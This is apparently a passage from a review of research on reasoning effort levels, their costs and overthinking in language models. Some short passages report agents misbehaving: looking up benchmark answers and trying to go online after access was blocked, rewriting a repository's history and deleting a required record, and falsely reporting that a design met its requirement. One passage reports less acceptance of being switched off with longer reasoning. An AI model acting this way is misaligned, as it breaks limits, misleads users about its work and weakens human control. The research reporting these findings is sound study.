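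OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (September 2025) gave early figures on adaptation by comparing GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for software work, with GPT-5 on requests from OpenAI's own employees. GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5 on the tenth of turns with the fewest generated tokens, and spent twice as long reasoning, editing, testing and revising on the tenth with the most.

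The gap between light and heavy turns widened a great deal in these figures. But OpenAI sorted the turns by how much the model wrote rather than by how much work they needed, so the figures don't show whether the model spent more effort on requests that needed more work. A model that stopped early on some hard requests would also have lowered the average for the lightest turns.

### What an explicit setting buys

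Claude Sonnet 5's documented default effort level was high, so setting effort to high should have been equivalent to leaving it unset. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) tested this on 30 problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, sending each problem five times with effort set to high and five times with no setting.

| | Effort set to high | No setting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 139 of 150 | 137 of 150 |
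| Mean cost per call | $0.0803 | $0.0700 |
| Median cost per call | $0.0417 | $0.0409 |
| Cost per correct answer | $0.0867 | $0.0766 |

The explicit setting cost about one cent more per call, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2 cents. Moon detected no difference in accuracy, but the interval ran from a loss of 2.7 percentage points to a gain of 4.7, so a modest benefit is still possible.

Anthropic states that setting effort to a model's default produces exactly the same behaviour as leaving it out, so the difference in cost does not show that typing "high" makes Sonnet 5 more expensive. Moon's software also made the high-effort call first in every pair, so something that changed between the first and second calls could have caused the gap. The nearly equal medians suggest that a few expensive calls account for much of it. One high-effort call, which cost 39 cents, accounts for about a quarter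 of the average difference. It got the answer right, while all five calls without a setting on the same problem gave the same wrong answer for a fraction of a cent each. Moon therefore treats the result as a description of one day's session and not as a general effect of the setting.

A developer who omits the effort setting still gets a default level, and needs the documentation for that exact model to know which one. Moon checked several models in July 2026 and found that the three GPT-5.6 models defaulted to medium effort. Claude Fable 5 had a documented default of high and always reasoned. Opus 4.8 also defaulted to high, but its documentation described reasoning as off unless the developer turned it on.

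### Gains and losses at higher effort

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured what more effort does by running the same tasks at all or nearly all of the effort levels each model offered, with the same prompts and agent software. They tested eight models: three from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, Claude Sonnet 5, and four models with downloadable weights (GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash). They left out the max level on the GPT and Claude models because of its price.

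Two of the four benchmarks, AIME and GPQA Diamond, required a single answer. There were ten attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems and four at each of the 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. The other two benchmarks tested agents on 89 terminal tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. To save money, the researchers ran each agent task only once per level.

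Higher effort usually raised the overall score, but by very different amounts. On AIME, GPT-5.6-luna, the smallest GPT model, rose from 75.7% at low effort to 96.7% at xhigh. GPT-5.6-sol, the largest, already scored 96.7% at low effort and reached 99.7%. Raising the effort level therefore helps less when the model already does well at a lower one.

An overall gain can hide losses on particular tasks. When Inkling went from low to medium effort on the science questions, it gained 21 questions and lost five, for a net gain of 16. A question counts as lost if the model solved it at the lower level but failed all four attempts at the higher one. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models failed at their highest level on some tasks they had solved at their lowest. GPT-5.6-sol gained five tasks and lost eight between high and xhigh, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

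Chance alone can produce such losses. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving a task at low effort and an 80% chance at high effort. With one run at each level, it will succeed at low effort and fail at high effort 14% of the time, even though more effort improves its chances.

To check whether the losses persist across repeated runs, Sun and colleagues analysed published runs of five of the models on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs per level. They did persist. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, gained seven tasks and lost 12 between high and xhigh. But four runs are still too few to rule out luck. A task that a model solves one time in five at both levels will look like a loss about 24% of the time. Sun and colleagues report that the reversals occur at rates comparable to chance, and do not treat them as evidence that higher effort makes a model worse at a given task.

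A user gets one run, and the reversals show that paying for the highest effort level doesn't guarantee success on a task that a cheaper run would have solved.

### The price of easy tasks

The evidence on cost is much firmer. For each model and benchmark, Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks the model solved at every effort level, so extra effort could not raise the success rate. The highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though most of the increases they describe were smaller. On Terminal-Bench, the average cost rose 2.5-fold for GPT-5.6-sol and threefold for Claude Sonnet 5 from low to xhigh.

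On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost for such a task rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Part of the increase came from longer reasoning, and part came from repeated input. An agent resends the task's history with every call to the model, and the provider charges for that input each time. GPT-5.6-sol made 14.7 calls per task at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh. If every call adds about the same amount of text, total input grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, so nearly doubling the calls should almost quadruple the input. The charge for input rose 3.5-fold, from $0.17 to $0.60.

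Sun and colleagues conclude that effort acts more like a fixed multiplier on computation than like a budget the model may leave unused. This is compatible with adaptive thinking, because a model can use less computation on an easy task than on a hard one at every effort level and still use several times more on the easy task at xhigh than at low.

Turning reasoning off can cost more than using low effort. On agent tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every effort level, the model needed 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. With reasoning off, input charges were 2.6 cents instead of about a fifth of a cent, and the total cost was 4.58 times as high. A little reasoning before each action apparently saved many actions. The amounts are tiny, but the ratio would matter to a company that runs millions of such tasks.

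### More checking and more looking up

Agents also behave differently at higher effort. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in a sample of runs at the lowest and highest effort levels that used reasoning. Evaluation steps, which include planning a check, running it and confirming the result, changed the most. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both levels, it averaged 6.6 evaluation steps at the lowest level and 12.3 at the highest. On tasks it failed at both, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. On the software repairs, all eight models checked more at the highest level, whether they passed or failed.

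These counts alone don't show that the extra checks were wasted, because a check can be worth making even if it finds nothing. Two runs show more clearly how checking can fail. In one, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort level reported that its design for inserting DNA met a numerical requirement, but the design failed the benchmark's own test of that requirement. The low-effort run passed. In the other, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository. At max effort, it checked more but also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a record that the task required it to keep, while its lower-effort run passed.

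Higher effort also led agents to look for existing answers more often. The original SWE-Bench Pro files contain each project's later history, including the correct repair. GPT-5.6-sol read that repair on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After the researchers removed the history and blocked most internet access, the model still tried to find answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh.

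This correction changes how much higher effort appears to help. With the history available, GPT-5.6-sol solved 61.4% of tasks at low and 77.3% at xhigh. Without it, the model solved 59.1% at both. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash still did clearly better at max than at low in the corrected version. With only 44 tasks, these percentages are rough, but anyone who picks an effort level from benchmark scores needs to know whether the agents could find the answers. In real work, looking up an existing repair is often sensible, and a high level may be useful partly because it leads the agent to look.

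### Adding the cost of waiting

A provider's bill leaves out the user's time. Sun and colleagues add it with a simple formula:

C_full = C_API + w · N / (3600 · r)

C_API is the provider's charge in dollars, *N* is the number of tokens the model generates, *r* is its speed in tokens per second, and *w* is the value of an hour of the user's time. Dividing *N* by *r* gives the wait in seconds, and dividing by 3,600 converts it to hours. The researchers set *w* to $33.54, the average hourly wage in the United States. At that wage, a model that writes 10,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second makes its user wait 100 seconds, which is worth about 93 cents.

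Across the agent comparisons, waiting made up between 58% and 98% of the full cost. For the repairs that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort level, the average bill at xhigh was $1.24, but the full cost was $4.62. The difference represents about six minutes of the user's waiting time.

The formula assumes that the user does nothing else while the model writes. Someone who starts an agent and goes to a meeting loses much less, so *w* should be close to zero. The formula also leaves out time spent in queues and on running tools. Because it ignores what happens if the answer is wrong, it isn't enough on its own to choose a level. A full comparison would add the probability of failure at each level multiplied by the harm a failure would do, as in the earlier example where a failure wasted either two minutes or ten hours.

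### Three ways to choose for each task

If no single level suits every task, the level should vary with the task. Sun and colleagues compared three ways of doing this.

In self-routing, the model reads the task and picks its own effort level before starting. In the test, the model was told to choose the lowest level it believed would succeed. Self-routing had no consistent advantage over assigning levels at random. One likely reason is that a bug report can look the same whether the cause is a misspelt word or a flaw in the whole design. The prompt left out how much harm a failure would do, so the test couldn't show whether models would choose higher levels when the harm would be greater.

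The researchers' second policy, naïve laddering, starts the agent at its lowest reasoning level. If an external check rejects the result, the agent starts over at its highest level, and the user pays for both attempts. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved 83.0% of tasks when it always ran at xhigh and 88.6% with laddering, which cost 17.4% less. With waiting time included, the saving was 26.3%.

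Suppose a low-effort run costs $1 and succeeds three times in four, and a top-level run costs $2.50. Laddering costs $1 plus another $2.50 in the quarter of cases where the first run fails. That averages about $1.63, or 35% less than always using the top level. Real savings are likely to be smaller, because the tasks that fail at low effort tend to be the expensive ones. If low-effort runs often fail or cost almost as much as top-level ones, laddering costs more than starting at the top level. On Terminal-Bench, laddering reduced costs for four models and raised them for the other four, by as much as 88.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. On the other three benchmarks, it saved money for nearly every model, with median savings of 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro.

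Laddering also matched or beat the highest level's success rate for every model on every benchmark, but the scoring method guaranteed this. The researchers reconstructed the policy from runs they already had and counted a task as solved if either the lowest-level or the highest-level run had solved it. This gave laddering a second attempt that the fixed policy did not get.

Sun and colleagues use the repeated DeepSWE runs to compare laddering with two attempts at the same effort level. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

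| Model | Low, then low | Low, then xhigh | Xhigh, then xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |

Even when an automatic check is available, the best policy depends on how much a solved task is worth. With the number of attempts equal, starting at the top level solves the most tasks and costs the most. For GPT-5.6-sol, replacing the second low-effort attempt with an xhigh one costs about $12 for each extra task solved. Making the first attempt at xhigh as well costs about $73 for each further task. A company that values a solved task at $30 should therefore start low and retry at xhigh, while one that values it at $500 should use xhigh from the start.

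The third policy is an oracle, which uses the recorded outcome of every run to pick the lowest effort level that succeeded. Nobody could use it in practice, because outcomes aren't known in advance, but it shows the best that any choice of levels could achieve on the recorded runs. With only one run per level, the oracle can pick a level that succeeded by luck, so its lead over the other policies probably overstates how much a better judge of difficulty could gain.

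### Why escalation needs a reliable check

Laddering depends on knowing when the first attempt has failed. The benchmarks use tests or answer keys to determine this. If a check wrongly accepts a bad result, the user receives it. If it wrongly rejects a good one, the assistant spends more effort on a second attempt that may be worse.

GPT-5.6-sol's results show how much a weak check would hurt laddering. At low effort, the model solved 68 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, and laddering solved about ten more. If the check had wrongly accepted half of those ten failures, laddering would have added only about five, and its success rate would have roughly matched that of always running at xhigh. It would still have been cheaper, but some users would have received faulty work marked as correct.

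The model's assessment of its own work is a poor substitute for an external check, as the run with the DNA design shows. A developer can sometimes write a test before the work begins, which may be easy for software. But only the user can reliably judge a condolence letter or a holiday plan. Escalation then requires the user to read a weak first result, notice what is wrong and ask again, which can easily take longer than a more careful first attempt would have.

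### Why buyers cannot judge what they needed

Economists call a service a credence good when buyers cannot tell, even afterwards, whether they needed as much of it as they bought. Car repair is an example, because a driver can tell that the car runs again but usually not whether it needed all the new parts on the bill. Sun and colleagues argue that reasoning effort is a credence good too. A user who gets a correct answer at high effort can't tell whether low effort would have given the same answer for a fraction of the price, nor can a user who gets a wrong answer tell whether a higher level would have helped.

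The buyer could rerun the task at another level, but that takes time and money, and the user already has an answer. One rerun also wouldn't show which level works better, because the same model at the same level can succeed once and fail the next time.

Users also can't inspect the hidden reasoning they pay for. OpenAI tells developers how many reasoning tokens the model wrote but doesn't show the text, though it can provide a summary. Sun and colleagues want providers to make these charges verifiable and to specify what each level controls. Verification would protect buyers from paying for tokens the model never wrote, but they still wouldn't know whether they needed the tokens it did write. That problem is harder to solve, and it matters more when the seller earns by the token.

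Buyers with many similar tasks can test the effort levels first. A company that handles thousands of insurance forms can run a few hundred of them at each level, compare the results with known answers, and pick the cheapest level that is good enough. Anthropic recommends this kind of test for its current models. The chosen level should suit the average form, but it may not suit a particular one. Someone who asks a single question about a lease has no sample to test, so they have to rely on the default and on the model's judgement of when to stop.

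## How much reasoning continues after the answer is found

To test how well a model judges when to stop reasoning, researchers find the earliest point in its reasoning trace where it could have answered correctly, then count the tokens that follow. Most find a lot of unneeded reasoning. They disagree much more about how often that reasoning turns a right answer into a wrong one, partly because some common measures exaggerate the harm.

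### Thirteen solutions to two plus three

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked several models for the sum of 2 and 3. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model with downloadable weights, solved the problem 13 times in one response. It added the numbers, counted objects, checked the result by subtraction, and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals. The first solution took 39 of the response's 901 tokens. On average, the reasoning models used about twenty times as many tokens on this question as conventional models (1,953% more).

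To measure this on a larger scale, Chen and colleagues split each response into solutions, stretches of text that each state an answer, and calculated the share of the response's tokens written by the end of the first correct solution. They counted a response with no correct solution as zero. For the sum above, the share is 39/901, or 4.3%. Across three sets of mathematics problems, it averaged between 42% and 52% for QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, so roughly half of the text came after the first correct answer. When a response contained a correct answer, the first solution was correct more than 92% of the time.

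Both models wrote more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones. QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions for the easiest problems in one set and 3.0 for the hardest, although its total token count rose with difficulty. The second solution often repeated the method of the first.

This measure can be applied only in hindsight. Suppose a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, and a further check repairs half of the wrong answers and spoils 3% of the right ones. Checking then raises accuracy from 80% to 87.6%. But the first answer was already right in four cases out of five, and in those cases the measure counts the whole check as waste. Checking may still be justified if the model can't distinguish those cases from the rest. Producing thirteen solutions to 2 + 3 is a clear failure because the chance of an error was close to zero before any checking.

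### Cutting a trace at every step

A model may be able to answer correctly well before it writes an answer down. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, look for that earlier point with a procedure called Step-wise Truncation Probing:

1. The model writes a complete reasoning trace.
2. The researchers divide the trace at blank lines and merge short neighbouring pieces, aiming for steps of about 256 tokens.
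3. They cut the trace after each step, tell the model that its reasoning is over, and have it write 16 answers from that point. They also do this with no reasoning at all.
4. They record the share of correct answers at each cut.

Only the answer is new each time, and the reasoning before the cut stays exactly as the model first wrote it. The procedure therefore follows a single trace instead of comparing a long trace with a different, shorter one.

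Let *P(k)* be the share of correct answers after *k* steps, *L(k)* the number of reasoning tokens up to that point, and *n* the number of steps in the full trace. The reference point is the shortest stretch of reasoning with the highest measured accuracy:

k* = min{ k : P(k) = maxⱼ P(j) }

The Overthinking Ratio is the share of reasoning tokens after that point, and Accuracy Degradation is the accuracy lost between that point and the end:

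OR = 1 − L(k*)/L(n)

AD = P(k*) − P(n)

Here is an invented trace of five steps with 200 tokens each.

| Steps kept | Reasoning tokens | Correct answers out of 16 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 25% |
| 1 | 200 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 400 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 600 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 800 | 13 | 81.25% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 12 | 75% |

Accuracy is equally high after two and three steps, its highest level, so the formula uses the earlier step. The Overthinking Ratio is therefore 1 − 400/1,000, or 60%, and the Accuracy Degradation is 12.5 percentage points.

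Guan and colleagues applied this to 963 questions in competition mathematics (AIME and the easier MATH500), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench). Six models each wrote 16 traces per question, about 92,000 in total. The averages below give each of the four benchmarks equal weight.

| Model | Mean reasoning tokens | Overthinking Ratio | Accuracy Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
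| GPT-OSS-20B | 4,963 | 41.1% | 7.68 points |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 10,970 | 70.5% | 9.07 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 10,031 | 74.4% | 5.64 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8,548 | 66.7% | 13.40 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7,576 | 64.8% | 9.50 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 7,598 | 68.6% | 8.88 points |

Across the six models tested, 64.3% of the reasoning came after accuracy peaked, and accuracy at the end was 9.03 points below the peak. The models still needed to reason, since accuracy averaged 36% with no reasoning and 72% with the full trace. All six are small models from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for today's leading systems, whose raw traces outsiders usually can't cut and restart.

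More reasoning after the peak didn't necessarily mean a larger drop in accuracy. On MATH500, 78.8% of the reasoning came after the peak but accuracy fell by only 1.83 points, while on the science questions 61.4% came after the peak and accuracy fell by 16.98 points. Late steps mostly left accuracy unchanged. The amount of wasted reasoning also varied by chance. Two traces by the same model on the same question differed in their Overthinking Ratio by 20 percentage points on average.

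The figures for lost accuracy are probably too high. Sixteen answers give only a rough estimate of accuracy at each cut, and the highest of many rough estimates is likely to be too high by chance. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly at each of 20 cuts, so that reasoning neither helps nor harms. The highest of the 20 measured values will average about 73%, so the measured loss will average about 23 points even though no accuracy was lost. If the true chance is 99% throughout, the measured loss will average about one point.

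Chance alone could produce part of the contrast between the science questions, on which these models were often unsure, and MATH500, on which they were right about 95% of the time. Guan and colleagues checked how the number of answers affects their results. The average loss would have been 11.07 points with four answers per cut and 9.87 with eight, compared with 9.03 with sixteen. The estimate was still falling at sixteen, so the true loss is probably smaller. The Overthinking Ratio also fell, from 74.7% with four answers to 64.3% with sixteen.

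### Scoring too much and too little together

A model that hardly reasons could avoid overthinking but would fail at hard problems. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a benchmark with an easy half and a hard half.

The easy half has 1,327 general questions from 72 fields and 133 simple mathematics problems. A typical question is how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is. A language model wrote the general questions and their answers, and the researchers kept only the questions for which the same model gave a matching answer in all eight attempts. The hard half has 550 puzzles of 11 types and 60 competition mathematics problems. The researchers looked for puzzle types on which a small reasoning model beat a far larger model without reasoning by more than 10 percentage points.

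On the easy half, the benchmark first calculates how often a model answers correctly with fewer than *t* reasoning tokens, and then averages the result over all values of *t* up to 1,000. This amounts to a simple rule. A correct answer that took *T* reasoning tokens earns 1 − T/1,000 of a point, or nothing if *T* is 1,000 or more, and a wrong answer earns nothing. On the hard half, the score is plain accuracy, however many tokens the model uses. If *E* and *H* are the scores on the easy and hard halves, the combined score is

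F₁ = 2EH / (E + H).

This kind of average stays close to the lower of the two scores. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 95.3 on the easy half and 9.8 on the hard half. An ordinary average would give it 52.6, but its combined score was 17.8.

| Model | Reasoning tokens per easy question | Easy-half score | Hard-half score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
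| GPT-OSS-120B | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning on | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning off | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, reasoning on | 1,632 | 14.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, reasoning off | 0 | 96.7 | 18.9 | 31.7 |

None of the 33 models did well on both halves of the benchmark. All of them are now old, so the scores don't measure how much current models overthink. OpenAI's o3, which scored highest, came out in April 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4 came out that May.

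Models in the benchmark also reasoned more in some cases where the question didn't need it. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question increased the reasoning by about 42 tokens. Questions with numerical answers also got much more reasoning than others, even when they only asked for a simple fact. Telling Qwen3 models not to overthink cut their reasoning on the easy half by 23% without reducing accuracy, while the popular phrase "Let's think step-by-step" increased it by about 10%.

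The scoring rule deducts the same amount for 300 tokens used on a question about a steel rod as for 300 used on any other easy question, regardless of how much a mistake would harm the user. It deducts nothing for wasted tokens on hard problems. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about 14,000 tokens per problem on the hard half, and its score would have been the same if it had used half as many with equal accuracy.

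### Stopping at the first right answer

Reasoning that continues after a model finds the correct answer wastes time, and it does harm if the model then abandons that answer. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish this harmful overthinking from verbose overthinking, in which the model keeps its correct answer. They cut each reasoning trace at every line break, force an answer at each cut, and record the first cut that gives a correct one. They then compare accuracy at that point with accuracy at the end of the trace.

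The researchers mostly studied five small models that answer questions about images. Stopping at the first correct answer raised accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points on average. The abstract gives the largest gain as 21%, but the results include a gain of 23.3 points for one model on one benchmark. Two models that reason about text alone gained even more. Qwen3 rose from 55.8% to 77.9% on GPQA science questions and from 58.3% to 91.7% on AIME 2025, and InternS1 gained 20 and 33 points on the same tests.

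No deployed model can stop this way, because finding the first correct answer requires comparing every intermediate answer with the true one, which the model doesn't have. Caldarella and colleagues acknowledge this and use the result only to measure how much harm overthinking does.

Counting a trace as a success if any of its intermediate answers is right overstates how often overthinking does harm. In a trace with a hundred steps, the model gets about a hundred attempts. Five independent random guesses among four options have a 76% chance of including the right one. A model's successive answers are far from independent, but a model that wavers between options on a question it can't solve will often pass through the right one. If it ends on a different option, the method records harmful overthinking, even though the model never had good grounds for the correct answer.

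Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be more common on multiple-choice questions, yet harmful overthinking affected 11% of solved multiple-choice questions and 24% of solved free-form ones. This is good evidence that guessing doesn't explain all harmful overthinking. The comparison would be stronger with the same questions in both formats, since the free-form ones may have been harder.

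Some individual failures are hard to explain as luck. In one trace, the model had to say which animal would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. It first gave the correct answer, krill, then changed it to herring, even though it explained that herring would increase. The researchers had another model classify 4,842 harmful traces. Most errors came from misreading the image or from faulty logic, and few from arithmetic. Simply stopping earlier did not reduce the harm.

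### Tasks that reward a quick answer

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which they expected more reasoning to lower accuracy. They tested nine models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1.

The simplest task is to count two fruits, an apple and an orange, when the prompt also contains irrelevant probabilities or computer code. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the distraction was mathematical and to about 80% when it was code. In the reasoning traces, models turn to the irrelevant details, consider the simple answer, and then go back to the details.

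OpenAI's models were less affected by these distractions but more easily misled by familiar wording. One question describes a room of people and the chance that two of them share a birthday, as in a well-known puzzle, and then asks how many rooms there are. Models often tried to solve the puzzle instead of answering "one". Adding irrelevant sentences made o3 more accurate, apparently because they made the question look less like the puzzle.

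In another task, the model predicts a student's grade from study time, sleep, stress and other habits. In the data, study time has a correlation of 0.73 with grades, and sleep has almost none (−0.10). As Gema and colleagues increased the reasoning budget from zero to its maximum, the correlation between Claude Opus 4's predictions and study time fell from 0.43 to 0.22, while the correlation with sleep rose from 0.30 to 0.57. Longer reasoning led the model to a plausible theory that the data don't support. Showing it 16 example students with their grades largely solved the problem, keeping the correlation with study time above 0.8 at every budget.

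The remaining capability task consists of logic puzzles with many clues. In longer traces, the models often tested every possible arrangement and questioned deductions that were already sound. The researchers also asked models how they would feel about being switched off. With more reasoning, the share of answers that accepted it fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and hardly changed for DeepSeek R1. Answers to most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

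These experiments show that reasoning can lower accuracy, but they give little evidence of how often it does so in ordinary use. The researchers found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, and most of the tasks are artificial. Still, people often paste irrelevant material into a request, and a model that tries to use all of it may well go wrong in the same way.

### Hard questions get long traces

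Many papers support the idea that overthinking can be harmful by observing that wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning traces. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* cites several studies that found this, along with others in which accuracy first rises with length and then falls. But hard questions lead to both long traces and wrong answers, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

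Studies have found that wrong answers tend to come with longer responses, but length alone can't show why, and researchers have explained the pattern in at least three ways. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested whether models can work out what people in a story believe. It found that errors cluster among extremely long responses, especially on the most complex benchmark, and attributed this to counterproductive reasoning. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) found longer traces behind wrong answers on visual reasoning tasks and concluded that difficult problems naturally need more exploration. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) also found more tokens in wrong answers, but attributed the errors to underthinking, because the models kept abandoning promising approaches before finishing them.

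Comparing several answers to the same question controls for difficulty. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared each trace's length with the average length of correct traces for that question. Length made little difference on questions that the models nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. On questions that a model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of a correct trace, and lower for traces that were much longer or much shorter.

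Gema and colleagues made a similar comparison by sampling five reasoning traces for each question and ranking them by length. On the fruit questions with five mathematical distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% among the shortest traces to 30% among the longest. Harder questions can't explain the difference, since each question contributed one trace to every rank.

Even this doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the errors. In one of two attempts at the same question, the model may make an early mistake, run into contradictions, and write a long trace while trying to recover. The mistake then causes both the length and the wrong answer. To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to set the amount of reasoning themselves. When Gema and colleagues asked for different amounts of reasoning on the logic puzzles, the decline was weaker and less consistent than when the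 models chose their own length. On the fruit questions, Claude Opus 4 got worse with more reasoning whether the researchers or the model set the length, which is much stronger evidence of harm.

### Following the same traces over time

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) shows how measured accuracy can fall as reasoning continues, even when the reasoning improves the answers. Researchers often plot accuracy against the number of tokens used so far, averaging over the traces that are still running. As easy questions finish, mostly with correct answers, the average increasingly reflects the hard ones.

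Suppose ten traces have each reached 2,000 tokens, and seven of them would give a correct answer at that point. Five of those seven then finish, leaving two traces with a correct answer and three with a wrong one. By 2,500 tokens, one of the three wrong answers has become right, so three of the five traces still running are correct. The plotted accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, even though one answer got better and none got worse.

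Zhou and colleagues separate the two effects with an exact formula. Let *M(T)* be the accuracy of forced answers among traces still running at *T* tokens, *A(T)* whether a particular trace's forced answer is correct at that point, and τ the length at which the trace ends. For a later point *T′*,

M(T′) − M(T) = E[A(T′) − A(T) | τ ≥ T′] + ( E[A(T) | τ ≥ T′] − E[A(T) | τ ≥ T] ).

The first term on the right is the actual effect of continuing, because it measures the change in accuracy for the same traces from one point to the next. The second is the difference in accuracy between the traces that continue and the whole group at the earlier point, before any further reasoning. In the example, accuracy among the five remaining traces rises from 40% to 60%, so the first term is +20 points. The second is −30 points, because those five traces start at 40% while the whole group is at 70%.

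The researchers applied the formula to six small models on MATH-500, forcing an answer every 512 tokens. The table shows the total changes between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, in percentage points.

| Model | Change in plotted accuracy | From changed answers | From traces finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
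| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

In all six models, the traces that kept going improved on balance. Five of the six accuracy curves still fell, entirely because the easier questions had dropped out. When the researchers raised the smallest model's limit to 16,384 tokens, plotted accuracy fell by 28.6 points between 4,096 tokens and the new limit, while answers within traces improved by an estimated 7.9 points. The 95% interval for that estimate runs from −4.4 to +21.8, so very long reasoning may have stopped helping.

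A model that keeps reasoning after reaching a correct answer sometimes loses it. To measure how often, Zhou and colleagues took 379 traces from the 1.5B model, regardless of how they ended, and had the model continue four times from the first checkpoint in each trace where the forced answer was correct. Continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of these checkpoints, all four continuations kept the correct answer, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. Stopping every trace at its best checkpoint would therefore save many tokens but gain little accuracy.

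### Why a good forecast cannot show the harm

Zhou and colleagues prove that training a program to predict, during the reasoning, whether the final answer will be correct isn't enough to detect harmful overthinking. They call the probability that the final answer will be correct the verdict, and the probability that an answer given now would be correct the commitment. Stopping improves accuracy only when the commitment is higher than the verdict.

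Suppose two reasoning traces each have a predicted 50% chance of ending with a correct answer, but an immediate answer would be right 75% of the time in the first and 25% of the time in the second. The model should stop the first and continue the second, even though the prediction is the same for both.

Tracking the prediction over time doesn't help either, because an accurate prediction already includes the expected effect of further reasoning, whether good or bad. It therefore neither rises nor falls on average, which makes it what mathematicians call a martingale. The commitment can rise or fall on average, and the gap between it and the verdict is exactly the accuracy that stopping would gain or lose.

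The answer a model commits to partway through its reasoning can also be misleading on its own. At 90 points where the 1.5B model had a correct answer, the researchers inserted a claim that there was an error, along with a wrong answer. When forced to answer immediately, the model was right only 32.2% of the time. When allowed to continue, it ended with the correct answer 93.6% of the time, almost as often as without the insertion. Cutting the trace at that moment would therefore make the model appear to have lost the correct answer, even though it usually recovers.

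### How large the harm is

The small loss in this study agrees with the results from Step-wise Truncation Probing on similar problems. Guan and colleagues also followed individual traces, and they found losses of 1.2 to 2.8 points on MATH500, depending on the model. On competition mathematics of this level, then, small models usually keep a correct answer once they have one, and most of their overthinking is wasteful rather than harmful.

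Traces that reach a correct answer early on but end with a wrong one don't seem much more common in harder mathematics. Zhou and colleagues found that they made up 3.8% of traces on OlympiadBench, where the 1.5B model got fewer than half of the problems right. The rate on MATH-500 was 3.4%, based on eight traces for each of 367 problems.

The much larger losses come from other kinds of question and other ways of measuring. GPQA is multiple choice, so a model that can't solve a question will sometimes guess the right option. If it then switches to a wrong one, both truncation studies count the change as harm. Zhou and colleagues tested only mathematics and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so their results can't show how much of the 17-point loss on science questions is real. Continuing several times from each correct answer, as they did, and repeating the test with the options reordered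 would help separate knowledge from luck.

Their criticism also doesn't apply to the questions about an apple and an orange. Gema and colleagues averaged over all questions at every budget, so the comparison left out no traces. Claude Opus 4 really did become less accurate on these questions when it was asked to think longer.

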